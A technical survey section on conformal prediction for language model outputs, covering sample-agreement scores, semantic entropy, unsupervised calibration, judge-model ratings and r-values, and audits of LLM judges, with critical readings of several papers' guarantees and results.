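When a service does not report its probabilities, a user can estimate them by asking the same question many times. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculate that estimating a response's probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, could take (1.96/0.02)² = 9,604 samples. They note that conformal prediction only needs scores that rank answers sensibly, and propose using about 30 samples. Frequencies from 30 samples can be off by up to 18 percentage points, but they still separate common answers from rare ones.

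Small samples produce many ties, because the frequency can take only 30 values. Answers sampled just once all have the same score, so a threshold admits either all of them or none. LofreeCP, the method that Su and colleagues propose, breaks the ties with two further terms:

score = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S

F is the response's share of the samples. H is the entropy of the samples, which is zero if all responses are identical and one if all are different. Higher entropy raises the scores of all responses to the prompt. S is the response's similarity to the most frequent response, measured with numerical representations of words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much H and S count.

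Suppose ten samples contain "Canberra" six times and "Canberra, ACT" and "Sydney" twice each, so H is 0.41. If "Canberra, ACT" has a similarity of 0.9 to "Canberra" and "Sydney" has 0.5, and the weights are 0.5 on H and 0.1 on similarity, the scores are −0.39 for "Canberra", −0.08 for "Canberra, ACT" and −0.04 for "Sydney", whereas the last two would tie on frequency alone.

The weights must be chosen carefully because the formula leaves out the similarity term for the most frequent response. With a large λ₂, "Canberra, ACT" would score better than "Canberra". Su and colleagues try 1,681 combinations of weights and keep the one that gives the smallest prediction sets on separate validation questions. But each combination's threshold comes from the calibration set, so the choice depends slightly on that set too. With thousands of calibration questions, the effect is probably negligible. Azizi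 avoids the problem by choosing the weight in CAELUM's score on one part of the data and setting the threshold on another.

In one experiment with 20 samples per question and an 80% coverage target, the two extra terms cut the average set from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27. Scoring by frequency alone also exceeded the target by more than any other version, as expected of a score with many ties.

### Likelihood and agreement at equal coverage

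Su and colleagues compared LofreeCP with likelihood scores on open models whose probabilities they could read. They took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and 5,000 from WebQuestions, a set of search queries, and counted an answer as correct only if it was an exact match. They used half of the questions for calibration and a quarter each for validation and testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table shows the average number of answers per set for Llama-2-13B. Measured coverage was within two percentage points of each target.

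| Dataset | Target coverage | Likelihood | Conformal Language Modeling | LofreeCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 2.25 | 2.29 | 2.19 |
| TriviaQA | 75% | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| TriviaQA | 70% | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| WebQuestions | 65% | 4.61 | 4.54 | 5.33 |
| WebQuestions | 60% | 3.01 | 2.86 | 2.68 |
| WebQuestions | 55% | 2.02 | 1.81 | 1.60 |
| WebQuestions | 50% | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.06 |

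LofreeCP usually had the smallest sets, 3% to 24% smaller than those from plain likelihood, but not at the strictest target on WebQuestions. Across the six combinations of three models and two datasets, plain likelihood had smaller sets in only two, and only at the strictest target. This may be because strict targets require sets to include answers that the model sampled only once or twice, which likelihood can rank but frequency barely distinguishes.

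In the WebQuestions experiment at 65%, Su and colleagues also grouped the questions by set size. Coverage in the worst group was 47% for plain likelihood and 61% for LofreeCP. The likelihood sets were smaller on average, but their size was a less reliable guide to whether they contained the right answer.

On multiple-choice questions from the same 16 MMLU subjects that Kumar and colleagues used, LofreeCP had the smallest sets in nine subjects and tied for smallest in three. Agreement scores can therefore reasonably replace token probabilities on short answers, and sometimes work better.

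Su and colleagues adjusted the error rates to what each model could achieve, so no free-text experiment aimed for more than 80% coverage, and one aimed for only 35%. At the easiest targets, sets averaged less than one answer, so some were empty. A procedure can return nothing for some questions and still meet its target when the user accepts more errors than the model's best single answers would make.

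At targets above the ceiling, set sizes no longer allow a comparison of scores, because nearly every candidate enters the set whatever the score.

### ConU: high coverage on a selected group of questions

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, group the samples into semantic clusters before counting them, so that paraphrases support one another. With the weights they used, a response's score is

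1 − F/2 − (1/2K) × Σ SₖFₖ

where F is the share of samples in the response's cluster, K is the number of clusters, Fₖ is the share in cluster k, and Sₖ is the response's similarity to that cluster. Dividing by K makes the same frequency count for less when the samples have many different meanings, much as the entropy term does in LofreeCP.

The experiments covered seven models, from LLaMA-2-7B to LLaMA-3-70B and GPT-3.5, on trivia, conversation and two medical exam datasets, with ten candidate responses per question. A response counted as correct if its similarity to the reference met a strict cut-off of 0.7. At a 90% target, coverage ranged from 90.2% to 100%. The average size of the prediction sets ranged from 1.03 responses for LLaMA-3-70B on TriviaQA to 4.28 for LLaMA-2-7B on MedQA, the harder of the medical datasets.

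ConU's coverage figures look much better than Azizi's, probably because ConU assumes that every question has an acceptable answer among those sampled, which excludes sampling failures. It reached 99.8% coverage on TriviaQA with LLaMA-3-8B at a 99% target. In the MiRD experiments, which also used ten samples and a cut-off of 0.7, the similar Llama-3.1-8B produced no acceptable answer to 10% of TriviaQA questions. A method that included such questions could hardly reach 99.8%.

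Wang and colleagues defend the assumption with a proof that, if sampling succeeds on all N calibration questions, it fails on a new one with probability at most 1/(N + 1). The proof uses exchangeability, but calibration questions chosen because sampling succeeded on them differ from a new, unchecked question. The small sets are therefore encouraging only for questions on which sampling succeeds.

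ConU could also have produced smaller sets by using Fisch and colleagues' rule, which records the lowest score among the acceptable responses to each calibration question. ConU instead records the score of the acceptable response most similar to the reference.

A separate test used AUROC to measure how well the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Over five models, ConU's agreement score averaged 0.82 on TriviaQA but only 0.65 on MedQA, which makes it a weak guide for medical questions. A likelihood-based measure averaged 0.64 on TriviaQA and 0.50 on MedQA, where it was no better than guessing.

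### Semantic entropy as a reason to abstain

Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. If meaning cluster k holds a share pₖ of the samples, the semantic entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Dividing by log K puts it on a scale from 0, when all samples have the same meaning, to 1, when the clusters are equally large. Semantic entropy gives one number per prompt, so it can help decide whether to answer but cannot rank the answers in a set.

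Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, raise the entropy when the agreement looks fragile, for instance when the largest cluster is small or its members differ a lot. In their example, a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers Sydney nine times and Canberra once. Each response can belong partly to both clusters, which gives weights of 0.87 and 0.13 and an entropy of about 0.55. Without the adjustment, the system would answer "Sydney", because the entropy is below the calibrated cut-off of 0.58. The adjustment raises the entropy to 0.62, so the system abstains.

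The adjustment seems to make entropy better at detecting wrong answers. With Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.65 for the entropy of token probabilities and 0.88 for the adjusted score. In another comparison on TriviaQA, the adjustment raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.77 to 0.88. Karimi and colleagues build prediction sets by averaging the adjusted entropy with a measure of how poorly a response fits the main clusters. At a 10% error rate, these sets averaged 1.07 responses, compared with 1.32 and 1.45 for two earlier conformal methods.

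The guarantee is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes a limit on the error rate among accepted answers, but the theorem guarantees that the system accepts at least 90% of the *correct* answers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and its score is random. A cut-off that accepts 90% of the right answers also accepts 90% of the wrong ones, so 60% of the accepted answers are wrong, and the theorem still holds.

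The measured error rates are lower than this, but the results do not fit the method as described. For target error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, the system accepted 55%, 76% and 89% of prompts, with error rates of 4.4%, 8.8% and 17.8% among the accepted answers. Under the stated rule, a smaller target raises the cut-off, so the system should accept more prompts at 5% than at 20%, but it accepted fewer. Either the experiment used a different rule or the table contains mistakes, and until this is resolved, the results are not reliable evidence that the method controls errors.

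### Calibrating without correct answers

Writing and checking reference answers is expensive, so Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, calibrate on responses alone. They turn each response into a vector of length one and compare it with the other responses to the same prompt. With n responses, the score is

1 − √(Σ cos²θ / n)

where θ is the angle between the response and each of the n responses, including itself. If three of four responses are identical and the fourth is unrelated, the identical ones score 0.13 and the fourth scores 0.50.

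The threshold comes from the scores of responses to earlier prompts. If the groups of responses are exchangeable across prompts and the responses within each group are exchangeable, the next response falls within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee does not depend on whether the responses are correct. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" nine times in ten, a set containing only Sydney covers 90% of its future responses but omits the correct answer, Canberra.

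Even this guarantee failed in one experiment, where coverage on search queries from NQ-Open averaged 89% against a 95% target. Pang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to near-ties between very similar responses, but ties can only raise coverage. A more likely cause is that the experiment, as they describe it, combined a separate quantile for each prompt, whereas the theorem covers a single quantile of all the scores together.

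Filtering out unusual responses improved average quality on every dataset, as measured by similarity to the reference answers. But Pang and colleagues had added noisy outliers to the responses, and a measure of agreement should catch that kind of error. The experiment is weaker evidence that filtering removes plausible mistakes that a model makes repeatedly.

Another procedure links agreement to correctness by using reference answers to choose how strictly to filter. It looks for a cut-off where the worst of the dropped answers are worse than the worst of the kept ones. This requires labels for calibration but not for new prompts. The theorem also assumes that the condition still holds at any stricter cut-off. This assumption can fail because a stricter cut-off may start to drop good answers and keep a bad one.

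### What coverage on a benchmark can show

Coverage on a random split of a benchmark mainly tests whether the code follows the theory. A shortfall is informative, as with the 89% on NQ-Open. In the Gemma-2B next-token experiment, one version covered only 76% of tokens against a 90% target, despite 3,000 calibration examples. That version only sharpened the probabilities, which amounts to using a different score. Proper calibration gives at least 90% coverage with any score, so the threshold or the code must have been wrong.

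Reaching the target coverage is much weaker evidence, as the formal logic questions and ConU's selected questions illustrate, and it does not show that the method works outside the benchmark. Raising the accepted error rate lowers the threshold, so sets shrink with any fixed score, including noise. This shrinkage therefore does not show that set size measures uncertainty, although Ye treats it as evidence that it does.

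Averages over many splits also hide the effect of an unlucky calibration set. Kumar and colleagues had only about 50 calibration questions in some subjects. For a set of that size, Vovk's formula gives a standard deviation in true coverage of about 4 percentage points.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

Agreement among samples is useful because mistakes often vary more than correct answers do. When Su and colleagues sampled Llama-2-7B 20 times on each of 2,000 trivia questions, the share of questions with no correct sample rose with the entropy of the answers. They also found that an answer's frequency rises with the probability the model gives it. This is expected, because with enough samples, a cluster's frequency approaches the total likelihood of its wordings. Agreement therefore corrects for length and paraphrase, but like likelihood, it gives a false answer a high score when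 the model favours that answer.

Karimi and colleagues call this the wrong-consensus trap. Their adjustment avoids it when nine answers are Sydney and one is Canberra, but not when all ten are Sydney. Their formula multiplies the odds u/(1 − u), where u is the entropy, by a factor between 1 and 2. When all the answers agree, the entropy is zero, so the odds remain zero and the system answers "Sydney" with the lowest possible uncertainty. Drawing a thousand samples instead of ten would only measure the model's preference more precisely.

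Calibration controls the overall error rate, but it can leave some sets short and wrong, or fill the sets with rare answers. Suppose the score is one minus an answer's frequency among ten samples, there are 99 calibration questions and the target error rate is 10%. If the right answer appears only once for 8 of these questions and more often for the rest, the threshold stays below 0.9. The set for the Australian question then contains only Sydney, so it is wrong but as short as the sets for easy questions. If the right answer appears only once for 12 calibration questions, the threshold rises to 0.9, and every sampled answer enters the set for its question. This adds Canberra, but it also adds rare answers to the sets for all other questions.

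When every sample gives the same wrong answer, comparing the samples cannot reveal the mistake, so detecting it requires other information. *Beyond Surface Statistics* uses the model's internal activations, and other methods use a judge model to rate each answer.

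## Experiments with quality scores from a judge model

A judge model that would itself answer "Canberra" can give "Sydney" a low rating even when all ten samples agree on it. With ratings from 0 to 10, for example, split conformal prediction works as follows:

1. Subtract the rating from 10 to get a nonconformity score. An answer rated 9.5 scores 0.5.
2. For each calibration prompt, record the score of an answer chosen as correct.
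3. Take the threshold from these scores by the usual rank formula.
4. For a new prompt, rate every candidate and keep those whose scores fall within the threshold.

### Which answer counts as correct

The guarantee applies to whichever answer step 2 records. A sound choice, following Fisch and colleagues, is to decide which candidates are acceptable by a rule that ignores the rating, and then record the best rating among the acceptable ones.

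If someone skips that rule and records the highest-rated candidate for each calibration prompt, the ranking argument implies that the highest-rated candidate for a new prompt falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. That candidate is in every non-empty set, so the theorem guarantees only that at least 90% of the sets are not empty.

A fixed cut-off on the judge's rating has a similar problem. If an answer counts as correct when the judge rates it at least 8, the guarantee is that the set will usually include an answer rated at least 8. A user can check that from the new candidates' ratings, without calibration. Calibration adds something only if the verdict on correctness is based on information that the rating lacks, such as a reference answer, and even then the verdict may be wrong.

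In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues sample several answers to each question and choose the one whose numerical representation is most similar, on average, to those of the reference answers. This choice doesn't depend on the judge, but it selects an answer even when every sample is wrong, so a guarantee built on it covers the sample closest to the references, not necessarily a correct one.

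### Tied ratings

Judges tend to give many answers the same rating. Suppose that of 99 calibration answers, 60 have a rating of 10.0, 35 have 9.5 and 4 have less. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th best rating, which is 9.5. Coverage now depends on what happens to new answers rated exactly 9.5:

| Rule for answers at the threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Keep them all | about 95% |
| Drop them all | about 60% |
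| Break ties at random | 90% |

Random tie-breaking gives each answer a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to order answers with equal ratings. The 90th answer is then the 30th of the 35 tied ones, and a new answer rated 9.5 is included about 83% of the time. Since no answers tie, the ranking argument gives exactly 90% coverage. However, the procedure discards about one in six of the answers rated 9.5 for reasons unrelated to their quality, and the same answer may be included on one occasion and not on the next. Keeping all ties is simpler and satisfies the guarantee, but it produces larger sets.

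Zeng and colleagues state a rule that drops all ties, which breaks the coverage guarantee. Their summary of conformal prediction and their algorithm both use a strict inequality, which excludes any answer whose score exactly equals the threshold. Their proof counts a miss only when a score lies beyond the threshold, so it supports the rule that keeps ties. The difference hardly matters for finely graded scores, but it matters for one version of their score, which can take only as many values as there are candidates (four for a typical multiple-choice question). Measured coverage in their image experiments was close to the target, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the code.

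Ties also limit how much a user can adjust the sets by changing the target error rate, α. In the example, the threshold is 9.5 for every α from 5% to just under 40%, so a user who accepts more errors within that range gets the same sets. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) shows the same effect with real ratings. It uses a judge's rating of a summary, from 1 to 5, to build a set of ratings that should contain the rounded average of three people's ratings. When Llama-3.1-70B rated coherence, coverage was 94.7%, 94.5% and 94.5% for coverage targets of 90%, 85% and 80%. The nonconformity score was the distance between two whole numbers from 1 to 5, so it could take only five values.

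Averaging a judge's possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, can give a finer score than a single whole-number rating and make exact ties rare. For example, if a judge gives the rating 9 a probability of 0.7 and the rating 10 a probability of 0.3, the average is 9.3. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds intervals around the ratings of one judge, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) around those of several. Both start from logits, the raw numbers used to compute these probabilities, so they require judges that expose their logits.

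### How far to trust one rating

Gupta and Kumar tested four judges on 240 summaries from the SummEval dataset. The largest judge of known size had 72 billion parameters. With a 90% coverage target, the sets for relevance averaged about three of the five possible ratings. The sets for fluency averaged 4.8 to 5.0 ratings, so they gave almost no information about how people had rated the summary. Gupta and Kumar explain that nearly all the summaries were fluent, which left the judges little to distinguish. But if people gave nearly all of them high ratings, a set containing just 4 and 5 would probably have done well. The wide sets therefore also reflect the choice of score, which penalises a judge that is consistently harsher than people.

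Consistently harsh ratings do not make the prediction sets worse, because the threshold falls with the ratings. The quality of the sets depends on whether the judge rates better answers above worse ones.

Gupta and Kumar also propose using a set's width, the number of ratings in it, as a sign of how reliable the judge is on that summary. Their formula gives little support for this, because once calibration has fixed the threshold, the width depends only on where the judge's rating lies on the scale. With a threshold of 1, a rating of 3 gives the set 2, 3 and 4, while a rating of 5, the top of the scale, gives only 4 and 5. Two judges can therefore agree on the width because they gave similar ratings, not because the summary is hard to judge. The correlation between width and the judge's error was 0.58 over all the data, but between −0.01 and 0.34 within each criterion.

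Their other experiment is more informative about ordering. Judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents in pairs. A cycle occurs when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no ranking fits its choices. When the judges compared coherence, 1% to 4% of all triples were cycles, depending on the judge, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a single cycle is a minor inconsistency. But for one document, Mistral-Small produced 17 cycles, more than the 14 expected from random choices.

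### Ranking answers by how steadily they stay near the top

If ratings fluctuate, a prediction set depends partly on chance. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with two candidates whose scores are normally distributed, one with mean 1 and variance 1, the other with mean 0 and variance 1,000. The second candidate is worse on average but scores higher almost half the time. A set based on a single score would often include it.

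Averaging repeated scores reduces this noise, but it also discards the information about which candidates had unstable scores. Zeng and colleagues keep that information in an r-value, a measure that statisticians had developed for ranking many noisy estimates. They assume that each candidate has a stable underlying quality and that its observed score is a noisy reading of it. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the quality is

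(τ²f + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²)

where f is the observed score, σ² is the variance of that score, and μ and τ² are the mean and variance of quality across candidates. The larger σ² is, the closer the estimate moves to the overall mean.

Suppose quality has a mean of 7 and a variance of 1, and two answers each have a rating of 9. The first answer's ratings have a variance of 0.25, so its estimated quality is 8.6. The second answer's ratings have a variance of 4, so its estimated quality is 7.4. The top 10% of candidates have a quality above about 8.3. The first answer has a 76% chance of being in this group, and the second has a 16% chance.

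An answer qualifies for the top 10% if this probability reaches a threshold set so that 10% of all candidates qualify. The r-value is the smallest top share for which an answer qualifies, so an answer with an r-value of 0.03 qualifies for the top 3% but no smaller share. When ratings do not follow a normal distribution, Zeng and colleagues rank the candidates once for each repetition and count how often each one reaches the top places.

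The r-value then serves as the nonconformity score, and coverage follows from the usual argument. The sets should be smaller, because as the variance of a wrong candidate's score grows without limit, its chance of entering the set approaches zero with r-values, compared with one half in ordinary conformal prediction. But right answers can also have unstable ratings. They receive the same penalty, so calibration must loosen the threshold to restore coverage. The theorem that r-values give smaller sets than ordinary conformal prediction avoids this difficulty by assuming that, at moderate variances, wrong candidates are no more likely to enter with r-values than without them.

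A little variance can also improve an answer's r-value in some cases, as a proof in an appendix shows. For example, an answer whose rating falls just short of the cut-off for the top 10% certainly doesn't belong there if its ratings are perfectly steady, but it might if they vary somewhat.

### Results for r-values

The clearest gains came from image models. With a 95% target on ImageNet, the CLIP model's sets shrank from 10.1 labels to 5.7, while plain averaging reduced them to 6.9. An appendix table that appears to cover the same model and dataset shows a smaller reduction, from 10.2 to 8.6. Across eight other models, the gain over an ordinary score fell from 34% for the least accurate model to 4% for the most accurate, whose scores left few unstable wrong labels to remove.

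GPT-4.1 reworded multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored the options under every wording. Because the scores came from the answering model, this experiment did not test judge ratings. At a 95% target, r-values gave smaller sets than averaging in 13 of 16 subjects, but the average difference was only 0.02 options. The largest reductions were in clinical knowledge, from 3.42 options to 3.31, and marketing, from 2.87 to 2.75. With random scores, sets would need to contain 3.8 options on average, and several subjects were close to that.

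Only one experiment used a judge. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o reworded each question, then rated the selected answer against the original question and every rewording, from 0 to 10 with one decimal place. Zeng and colleagues' table of the ten answers with the best r-values has four rated 10.0 and six rated 9.9. The shared ranks in the table imply that 11 answers tied at 10.0 and 19 at 9.9, so the r-values distinguished between answers with the same rating.

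It is less clear that the r-values separated the answers in a useful way. According to the text, answers with steadier ratings rank higher, but the top answer had a standard error of 0.71 and ranked above one with the same rating and a standard error of 0.53. The appendix result on small variances may explain this. Seven of the answers rated 10.0 also ranked below answers rated 9.9, so the r-value did more than break ties. An answer that averages 10.0 on a scale that ends at 10 cannot have variable ratings, so the listed rating is probably the one for the original question, not the average that the method describes.

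Another problem is that some of the variability may come from the judge's instructions and not from real doubt about the answer. GPT-4o received all versions of a question together, with instructions to use the full range of decimals and not to give every question the same score.

Zeng and colleagues report neither coverage nor set sizes, so the experiment shows that repeated ratings can break ties, but not that breaking them this way leaves fewer wrong answers in a set. They describe the result as a better ranking, not a full solution for open-ended answers, where correctness is often a matter of degree and the number of possible responses is practically unlimited. They also caution that the method depends on a good estimate of variability and helps little when a model's scores are already stable.

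### A judge for logic programs

Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, applied Conformal Language Modeling to programs instead of prose. They used StepGame, a dataset of questions about the relative position of two objects, which must be inferred from a chain of up to 24 stated relations between objects. Llama-3.1-8B translated each question into an answer set program, which is a list of logical facts and rules, and the solver clingo then computed the answer.

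The admission function accepted any program that clingo could parse. This rule is objective and needs no reference answer, but it checks only grammar. The guarantee is therefore of a program that runs, even if its answer is wrong. Kaur and colleagues list one error in which the model translated "above N and to the right" as "above", and a program with this error still parses.

Accuracy still rose considerably. On questions with one relation, Conformal Language Modeling answered 80% correctly, compared with 45% for a single program from the same model. The comparison favors Conformal Language Modeling, because a prediction set can contain several programs and the baseline had one attempt. Kaur and colleagues do not report set sizes, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from extra attempts.

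In this first experiment, token likelihood measured quality and word overlap (ROUGE-L) measured similarity. A second experiment replaced word overlap with a judge, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on about a third of the training data. Likelihood still measured quality, although Kaur and colleagues describe the judge as doing so. The judge compared two programs by subtracting one's average log-probability from the other's. This is an odd measure of similarity, because two unrelated but equally probable programs get a value of zero, just as two identical programs do.

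The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with 200 test questions per column.

| Calibration questions | Similarity measure | 1 relation | 2 relations | 3 relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 relations | Word overlap | 80.0 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| 1 to 5 relations | Judge | 80.0 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| 1 relation | Word overlap | 71.5 | 65.5 | 55.5 |
| 1 relation | Judge | 76.5 | 68.5 | 60.5 |

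With mixed calibration questions, the judge's only advantage was 1.5 points, or three questions out of 200, which could easily be due to chance. The gains of 3 to 5 points with one-relation calibration are more suggestive, but they have no error bars. The fine-tuned judge also solved the task by itself with 100% accuracy, so anyone who had such a judge could get the answer from it directly.

Kaur and colleagues did not test the judge on longer chains. With word overlap and mixed calibration, accuracy fell to 65% at five relations and 0.5% at fifteen. The calibration questions had no more than five relations, so the theorem did not apply to longer ones. More fundamentally, resampling cannot help much when the model almost never writes a correct program.

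### Shortlists that contain the response people prefer

Some judges choose among responses instead of rating them one by one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, ask a judge which of 5, 10 or 20 candidate responses people would prefer. Their target is the response people prefer, which may not be correct.

The method first builds a shortlist. The judge ranks the candidates by their estimated probability of being the preferred response, and the nonconformity score is the rank of the response that people preferred. Suppose this response ranks first for 55 of 99 calibration prompts, second for 25, third for 14 and lower for 5. With α = 0.1, the 90th smallest rank is 3, so every new prompt gets a shortlist of the judge's top three. Coverage in this example is about 94%, above the 90% target, because many prompts tie at rank 3 and the shortlist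 covers all of them. In six configurations that Li, Zhou and colleagues list, the shortlist missed the preferred response between 6.5% and 9.9% of the time.

This kind of shortlist has the same length for every prompt, so its size doesn't show which prompts are hard. The second stage indicates this by abstaining when the margin between the two best candidates on the shortlist is too small. Otherwise, it picks the winner. Fixed sequence testing sets the required margin so that the judge picks wrongly from at most a share ε of the shortlists that contain the preferred response. With α = ε = 0.1, at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the decisions should match human preference, with 90% confidence.

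This combined guarantee also assumes that shortlists do not miss the preferred response more often when the margin is large. The data support this assumption. For GPT-OSS-120B on a dataset of summaries, the miss rate was 7.1% overall but only 0.3% among prompts with margins of at least 0.8. The proof has another gap because it treats the shortlist's 90% coverage as certain for the calibration set in use, whereas the theorem guarantees it only on average over calibration sets. With about 1,500 calibration examples, coverage for a given set typically differs from that average by less than one percentage point.

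The two stages address a weakness of accepting every confident choice. When a judge divides its probability among many candidates, higher confidence no longer reliably means better agreement with people. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared agreement at 20 confidence levels and counted how often a stricter level had lower agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B on the summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with 5 candidates and 34% with 20, while chance would give 50%. Within each of the two stages, it happened in at most 4% of comparisons.

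With ten candidates per prompt, GPT-OSS-120B matched human preference on 58% of the summaries when it had to decide every case. With a single-stage rule for abstaining, it decided 56% of cases and agreed with people on 85% of those. With the two-stage method, it decided 70% and agreed on 89% of those. The smaller Llama-3-8B decided 35% of cases with the single-stage rule and 45% with the two-stage method.

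Li, Zhou and colleagues put more weight on how often each method met the 81% target over 1,000 random splits of the data. The single-stage rule met it in 76% of splits and the two-stage method in 97%. The 76% figure is inconsistent with the single-stage rule's reported agreement, which had a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points across splits. With those values, agreement could fall below 81% in at most about one split in six, even allowing for rounding, but the reported failure rate is nearly one in four. The average agreement and the share of cases decided are a safer basis for comparing the methods, if they are correct.

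The test data were also partly artificial. The four datasets contained human comparisons of pairs of responses. When a prompt had too few responses, other models wrote more, imitating a response that people had not preferred. Nobody compared these additions with the preferred response. For a prompt with only two original responses, eight of ten candidates would be these additions, which may be easier for a judge model to rule out than original responses.

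### Set size, cost and access compared with likelihoods

None of these experiments compares the size of the sets produced by judge ratings and by the answering model's likelihoods at equal coverage. Zeng and colleagues reported no sets for their judge, Kaur and colleagues kept likelihood as the quality score, and Li, Zhou and colleagues used only scores from judges. Judges may well produce smaller sets than likelihoods on questions where a model repeats a mistake.

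Likelihoods take less computation than judge scores because a model computes them while it writes. Rating 20 candidates once each takes 20 additional judgements, and repeated ratings multiply that number. Li, Zhou and colleagues run the judge five times on each prompt, with different examples in its instructions each time. Zeng and colleagues report that writing and evaluating 20 rewordings of a question takes 2 to 3 seconds with GPT-4.1.

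The paper reduces computation by passing a prompt to a larger judge only when a smaller one abstains. A chain from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B decided 81% of the summary prompts, compared with 70% for GPT-OSS-120B alone. The largest judge made 29% of the chain's decisions, and the paper concludes that fewer than 30% of prompts need it. But it must also read the 19% of prompts that no judge decides, so about 42% of all prompts reach it.

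A judge model needs only the text of a response, so unlike likelihood scoring, it works with services that hide their token probabilities. The judge's own probabilities also may not matter much. In the single-stage comparison with GPT-OSS-120B, counting each candidate's wins across the five runs decided 54% of the summary prompts. The best probability-based score decided 56%, and a simpler one decided 52%.

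The task also affects how good a judge must be. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) uses a model's scores only to decide which answers to check first with a resource-intensive test, such as running a program. It assumes that, for any one prompt, an answer with a higher score is at least as likely to pass. On prompts with at least one correct sample, the most efficient fixed plan that always found a correct answer used 2.9 times as many resources as the paper's adaptive method on contest mathematics and 5.5 times as many on programming.

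A conformal threshold applies the same cut-off to every prompt, so the judge must rate answers consistently across prompts as well as rank them correctly within each one. Suppose a judge gives correct history answers a 9 and correct law answers a 6, and gives wrong answers two points less. It ranks the answers to each question perfectly, but a threshold of 6, which includes the correct law answers, also includes wrong history answers rated 7. Li, Zhou and colleagues use ranks instead, which removes this problem but gives easy prompts the same number of responses as hard ones.

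## Audits of judges used to decide which answers are correct

When a judge is used only to score answers, a poor one makes prediction sets larger, but the coverage guarantee still holds because calibration adjusts the threshold for the judge's mistakes. Mistakes can be more harmful when the judge labels the calibration answers, because the guarantee then applies to answers the judge would label correct, even if they are wrong.

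### A bound for judge-made labels

Say that a prediction set passes if the judge would accept at least one of its answers, and succeeds if at least one is truly acceptable. Calibration on the judge's verdicts ensures that at most a share α of sets do not pass. A set that does not succeed either does not pass or passes because of a wrong answer, so

true failure rate ≤ α + P(the set passes but contains no acceptable answer).

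The second term grows with the number of answers. If the judge accepts each wrong answer independently with probability 0.05, it accepts at least one answer in a set of five wrong ones with probability 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23. With 20 wrong answers, the probability is 0.64.

A judge that accepts wrong answers can hide sampling failures, in which none of the sampled answers is right. Suppose a model samples 20 answers per prompt, all of them are wrong for 20% of prompts, and the judge always accepts a right answer. If the judge rejects every answer in only 36% of the all-wrong sets, the sampling-failure rate appears to be 0.2 × 0.36 = 7%. A target error rate of 10% then looks achievable, although at least 20% of the prediction sets will contain no right answer. With 50 samples per prompt, the apparent rate would fall to 1.5%, even if none of the extra answers were right.

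The judge can also reject right answers, which makes the true failure rate lower than the bound. These wrong rejections matter less as sets grow, because a set with several right answers fails only if the judge rejects all of them. Wrong acceptances matter more in larger sets, because accepting one wrong answer is enough to pass a set that contains no right answer.

In practice, a judge's verdicts are not independent. It will usually give twenty copies of "Sydney" the same verdict, so the chance of a wrong acceptance grows more slowly than the formula predicts. However, a judge that makes the same mistake as the model will accept "Sydney" almost every time. A judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers on average can still accept nearly all the wrong answers to a particular group of questions.

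### How often judges agree with people

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters which of two responses was better. When the models read each pair once, they agreed with people on 73% to 78% of pairs from MT-Bench, 76% to 88% from RewardBench and 75% to 80% from Chatbot Arena. Guessing would give 50%. On JudgeBench, which is harder and covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the two smallest models chose correctly about 60% of the time.

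Some of these errors come from the order of the responses. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports that when the two responses in JudgeBench pairs swapped places, JudgeLM-7B gave the same verdict 40% of the time and o1-preview 85% of the time. Newer judges would presumably do better on both measures, but each one still needs to be checked on the task at hand.

A judge's agreement rate on pairs of responses does not give the quantity in the bound, because a judge can pick the better of two wrong responses and still accept both when it rates them one at a time. Ratings of single responses are closer to what calibration needs, because a cut-off turns them into verdicts on whether each response is correct.

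### Conformal sets and intervals around ratings

In Gupta and Kumar's audit of summary ratings, described earlier, the prediction sets contained an average of about three of the five possible ratings for relevance and nearly all five for fluency. Depending on the judge, they averaged 3.0 to 4.5 ratings for coherence and 4.5 to 5.0 for consistency (whether the summary agrees with its source). All 16 combinations of four judges and four criteria reached the 90% coverage target. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge, and that users should trust ratings of relevance and coherence more than ratings of fluency and consistency.

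*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* tests methods that use human ratings to learn how to turn a judge's logits for the ratings 1 to 5 into a prediction interval. The experiments compared nine conformal methods and three judges on 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, 1,400 dialogue summaries, and four reasoning datasets of about 200 examples each. Each dataset was randomly split 30 times, with half used for calibration and half for testing.

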